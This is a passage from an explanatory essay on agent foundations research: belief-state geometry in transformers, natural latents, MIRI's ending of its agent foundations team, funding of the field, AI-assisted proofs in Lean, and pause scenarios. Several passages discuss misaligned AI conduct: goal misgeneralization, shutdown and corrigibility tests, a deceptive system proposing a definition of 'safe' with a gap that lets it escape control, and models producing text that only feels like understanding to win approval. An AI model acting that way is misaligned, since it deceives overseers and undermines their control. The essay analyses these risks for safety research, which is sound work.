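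In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol from such sources, without showing them the hidden states. The researchers then found a linear map, essentially a weighted sum for each coordinate, from the networks' internal activity to the correct belief state, and this map reproduced the fractal. The internal activity also contained information about the more distant future that wasn't needed to predict the next symbol.

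This result shows where in a network the knowledge is and what form it takes, whereas the theorem about world models by Richens and colleagues lets an observer reconstruct an agent's knowledge from its choices. In 2025, some of the same researchers extended the theory to explain why activity in intermediate layers differs from the ideal. A transformer's attention mechanism processes earlier symbols in parallel, which limits how the network can combine them. These experiments still use small networks and sources whose hidden states the researchers know. Nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the method is much harder to apply to a large language model.

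Shai and colleagues used a theory to predict a specific structure before they looked for it, so their work is the best example of deep learning research using a theoretical result. But the theory comes from computational mechanics, a field that the physicist James Crutchfield and others began to develop in the 1980s, and not from agent foundations. One of Shai's co-authors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, also works on agent foundations, and the alignment community took an early interest in the result. At most, agent foundations helped bring the theory to the attention of people who study neural networks. Still, the success counts against the general claim that a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning can't describe trained networks, since a belief state is exactly what an ideal Bayesian observer would have.

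### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents is closer to the original aims of agent foundations. They want to know when two minds that learn about the same world will have concepts that can be translated into each other. If an AI system's concepts have no human counterpart, people can't specify what they want it to care about.

A latent is a variable that isn't directly observed but helps explain what is. For example, suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, and the coin's bias is the latent. It is natural, in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because it meets two conditions:

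- Mediation: anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second 500 tosses by looking at the first 500.
- Redundancy: either half of the tosses is enough to work out the bias approximately. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, 500 tosses typically give an estimate within about 2 percentage points.

A latent that combined the bias with the result of the first toss would fail the second condition, because nobody could work out that result from the last 500 tosses.

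In a 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different latents. They prove that if the first agent's latent meets both conditions, and the second agent's latent also makes the observations independent of one another, then the second agent can translate the first's latent into its own terms. The result holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met, which is essential for any real application. They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

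This addresses a question Soares raised about the diamond-making AI, which is how a goal can keep referring to the same thing when a system's concepts change. But it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and a system that understands far more than people will make better ones. Many things people care about may also fail the redundancy condition. A person's wishes, for example, may leave few traces in the rest of the world.

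The theory doesn't yet have a place on the scale because its use in deep learning is still mainly a hope. Arb Research describes the aim of such work as finding the concepts that structure a system's understanding, then using them to inspect the system or to replace its goal with one that people choose. Replacing the goal requires the network to contain something like a separate, replaceable goal, and none of the CoinRun experiments tested for one.

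The table compares the cases. The last column rates how directly the later research drew on agent foundations, not how valuable the research was.

| Concept | Later use | Place on the scale | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of Goodhart's law | Interpreting the curves for over-optimized reward models | Borrowed word | Moderate: Gao and colleagues cite the taxonomy but derived their formulas from data |
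| Mesa-optimizers | CoinRun and maze experiments on goal misgeneralization | Designed experiment | Strong, although the experiments test behaviour and not internal search |
| Corrigibility | Training simple agents to be neutral about when they shut down | Used result | Strong, but unproven for capable agents |
| Corrigibility | Shutdown tests on language models | Designed experiment | Moderate: companies would need such tests anyway |
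| Decision theory | Newcomb-like questions for language models | Designed experiment | Moderate: the central puzzle comes from philosophy |
| Belief states | Predicting the geometry of activity inside transformers | Used result | Weak: the theory comes from physics |
| Natural latents | Proposed methods for translating a network's concepts | None yet | Direct, but still mostly theoretical |

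## Whether the theory can arrive in time

Ideas from agent foundations have taken years to reach even simple experiments. Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimizers in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues published their tests of misdirected goals two years later. MIRI's paper on corrigibility appeared in 2015, and Thornley's group trained its first shutdown-neutral agents in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety team considers it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. The advice to clarify concepts first is therefore useful only if people can do so before powerful AI is built, or can delay its development.

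### MIRI's change of course

MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. MIRI said the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming, and it recruited software developers for them. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the projects still aimed at deconfusion. MIRI kept most results private, so outsiders know the projects only from short descriptions. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent.

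Three years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. They gave up partly because progress was slow. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so researchers should abandon work that was going too slowly and try something else. But he still had some hope in the theory, and a few of his colleagues stayed on to try to rescue the project.

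MIRI's more theoretical research, including agent foundations, continued while it scaled back the projects it had begun in 2017. In the same year, it named two theoretical frameworks, infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work. To build a Cartesian frame, a researcher lists the ways the agent could be and the ways the rest of the world could be, and writes down which world results from each pair. This doesn't require assuming that the agent and its environment exchange signals through a fixed channel. For example, someone might carry an umbrella or not, and it might rain or not, which makes four possible worlds. The person can ensure that they have an umbrella but not that it rains. If the person's options also include "carry an umbrella only if it rains", the person must be able to observe the weather. What an agent controls and what it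 observes therefore depend on how the researcher divides up the situation.

Still, the failure is some evidence about deconfusion in general. MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, could choose its own problems, and had been thinking about them for longer than almost anyone. Yet it didn't get the results it hoped for in three years, and it couldn't tell why.

In 2023, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It explained in its April 2024 newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

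In June 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes" because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The process that led to the decision had also taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

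MIRI didn't make the decision for lack of money. At the end of 2024, it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. By then it had concluded that alignment research across the whole field, including the work on neural networks, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster.

### Too slow or mistaken

MIRI said it ended the work in 2024 because there wasn't enough time. It praised what the team had done and didn't say that the approach was wrong. But if time was the only problem, it is odd that MIRI stopped supporting the research just as it began to campaign for more time. One reader commented under the announcement that people want a pause so they can use it, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor work on the problems they would have to solve. Another argued that delaying AI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year.

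Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. So the decision included a judgement that the approach was less promising than other uses of MIRI's resources, which is much weaker than judging it mistaken.

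It's also hard for outsiders to distinguish slow research from stuck research. Alex Altair, who has worked on agent foundations since the beginning of 2022, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) that he expected even incremental results to take years. By the end of the third year he should have something he could write up as a paper, and by the end of the sixth, around the beginning of 2028, he hoped for a substantial body of results, even if they were negative. This schedule can't be used to catch a mistake early, because a researcher on the wrong track could also spend three years without notable results.

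A commenter asked Altair how he would know if he was making real progress, and whether researchers could find out sooner than after "a few years". Another commenter replied that pressure for quick feedback would push people towards problems that are easy to assess. Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. The warning is fair, but most people who are confused about something for ten years don't end up with a comparable theory. The first commenter agreed that too much emphasis on speed could do damage, but thought researchers still had to try to find out sooner.

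Altair thinks an additional person would do more good by slowing down AI than by working on agent foundations. He works on the theory because he is better at it, and he hopes others will handle policy. If he is right, the case for the research depends partly on who is available to do it, since a mathematician who would make a poor lobbyist gives up little by choosing theory.

### Who does the work now

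The research continued after the team left MIRI, but it is no longer based at a single organization. Iliad is one group that brings the researchers together, through conferences on the mathematics of alignment. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for the third conference on the subject, a five-day meeting of about 35 people planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

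The individual groups are much smaller. Altair runs Dovetail, which studies optimization and agents. In a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, he put its size at an average of two full-time equivalents that year. Vanessa Kosoy leads work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which grew out of the same concerns as infra-Bayesianism and whose goal is a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural latents. Demski has returned to the tiling agents problem.

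Arb Research surveyed all of technical AI safety for the year ending 30 November 2025. The table shows its figures for the theoretical agendas closest to agent foundations, with two other areas for comparison.

| Research agenda | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth, Lorell and others) | 10 | 1 to 10 |
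| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy and others) | 6 | 3 |
| Tiling agents (Demski) | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Control: getting useful work safely from AI that may be misaligned | 22 | 5 to 50 |
| Reverse engineering the algorithms inside networks | 33 | 100 to 200 |

These numbers are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, some people appear under several agendas, and a blog post counts as much as a long paper. Still, the four theoretical agendas together produced about as many listed items as the reverse engineering of networks, with far fewer people. We can't tell from a count of items whether the theorists are getting closer to a theory anyone can use.

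Some of the money now comes from governments. Kosoy's funders include two British public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The AI Security Institute also funds outside alignment research through its grant programme, the Alignment Project. Public funders could make the field less dependent on a few donors and on the opinions of one institute's leaders, but they can't do much about the shortage of people who know the subject well enough to contribute.

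### What AI could take over

AI systems might make up for the shortage of people. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof has to state every definition and justify every step by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step, so a reader who trusts that program doesn't need to trust the author. This matters because OpenAI has acknowledged that its results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

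This could help a great deal with the parts of agent foundations that are ordinary mathematics. For instance, Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether their corrected version of joint AIXI learns to predict environments that involve chance. The question is precise, and a machine could check the answer. A theorist who now spends months on such a proof might get one in a day, or get a counterexample showing that the claim is false.

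But Lean can't check whether a definition captures the idea people wanted to understand. It will accept a proof that Yudkowsky's measure gives the bottle cap 100 bits, even though a bottle cap shouldn't count as an optimizer. If a definition is so strict that no agent can meet it, Lean will also accept a proof that every agent meeting it is safe, because a statement about all members of an empty set is always true.

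How much AI can speed up the theory depends on what slows researchers down. In its 2020 statement, MIRI observed that progress often stalls because researchers think about a problem in the wrong terms or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. If a project needs seven years to find the right definitions and three more to prove things about them, an AI that speeds up only the proofs can't shorten the project to less than seven years.

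AI can help with definitions indirectly, though. People can list cases they agree on, such as that the bottle cap is not an optimizer and a person building a house is. An AI system can then apply a proposed definition to each case and look for new cases where it gives a strange result. It could easily have found that Flint's program for the square root of two reaches the wrong answer when it starts from −1. It could also check that a definition isn't empty by finding at least one example that satisfies it. People would still have to judge the cases, but they could reject a bad definition in an afternoon rather than after a year of building on it.

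Some people want to go further and hand the conceptual work to AI too. An AI system could suggest thousands of definitions, knows more mathematics than any one person, and doesn't need the years of training that a human researcher does. One commenter on MIRI's decision to end its team had drafted an open letter against it, partly because he wanted this kind of research to be ready for a possible "AI assisted research window", a period when AI can already speed up research but people can still control it. On this view, a few experienced theorists would be valuable because they would know what to ask for and which answers to reject. He never published the letter. After talking to the team, he decided that its members would be better off in their own organization than in one with little hope for their work.

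Soares and Fallenstein argued against delegation in 2014 because a system might deceive its programmers. That danger is small when Lean checks the output, because a deceptive system can't get a false proof accepted. It is larger for definitions, since such a system could propose a definition of "safe" with a gap that would let it escape control, and people who are confused about the concept are the least likely to notice.

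The danger exists even without deception. Developers train models on human approval, so a model asked to clarify a concept will tend to produce text that makes readers feel they understand it. By Goodhart's law, that feeling will become a worse sign of understanding as models get better at producing it. This is also Shimi's trap of formalizing too early, but with models, researchers would fall into it much faster.

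Even honest suggestions would take time to assess. If a model wrote 722 manuscripts on agent foundations and each took one expert a week to judge, the 35 people at the Pittsburgh conference would need almost five months to review them all. For now, the sensible division of work is for AI to prove theorems, search for counterexamples and test definitions, while people decide which definitions to keep. Delegating that decision too would require a way to check the system's judgement that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. For example, researchers could ask it to clarify concepts that experts have already clarified but that its training data doesn't cover, and compare the results.

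### What a slower pace would buy

AI can speed up work on the theory, but it can also speed up AI research, which may leave less time for that work. Suppose the theory needs 20 more years of work at today's speed, and powerful AI is six years away.

| What happens | Years available | Speed of theoretical work | Work done, in years at today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6 | Same | 6 |
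| Governments halt AI development for four years | 10 | Same | 10 |
| AI doubles the speed of theory | 6 | Double | 12 |
| Both of these | 10 | Double | 20 |
| AI doubles the speed of theory and of AI development | 3 | Double | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Extra time and extra speed multiply, so a halt is worth more if AI can help with theory while it lasts. Without a halt, AI assistance helps the theory arrive in time only if it speeds up theory more than it speeds up AI development. Current evidence doesn't settle which it speeds up more. Mathematics is one of the things AI does best, but companies put far more people and money into AI development than anyone puts into agent foundations.

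The pauses of 2026 were much too short to matter on this scale. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), which is less than 1% of the six years Altair allowed himself. In September, it paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). This pause has no fixed length, but it will end when engineers have improved the safeguards, which doesn't require a theory of agency. A broad pause could even slow the theory a little, because OpenAI's restrictions covered tool use by its most capable models, and running a proof checker is tool use.

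A lasting slowdown would make more difference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies should pace themselves, but President Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI. If companies took twice as long over each step, theorists would have twice as long to work, but so would people who test and repair trained models, who can show results within months. A moderate slowdown would therefore help both kinds of research without making theory the better choice.

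The long halt that MIRI wants would favour theory more clearly. If companies stopped building more capable systems, researchers could still study existing models, but they would learn less and less about stronger ones. They would have to reason about those in advance, as agent foundations tries to do. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use the halt to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Even then, as the reader who questioned MIRI's decision pointed out, it would make sense to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

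Nobody can count on a halt, but the possibility is a reason to keep the field going. After his first year, Altair had learned a lot of technical material but had no notable results, and new researchers would probably start just as slowly. Arb Research estimates that technical AI safety as a whole grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, a field of 35 people would take six years to triple in size, and a field restarting from nothing would take much longer to reach that size. People could need most of a four-year halt just to learn the subject.
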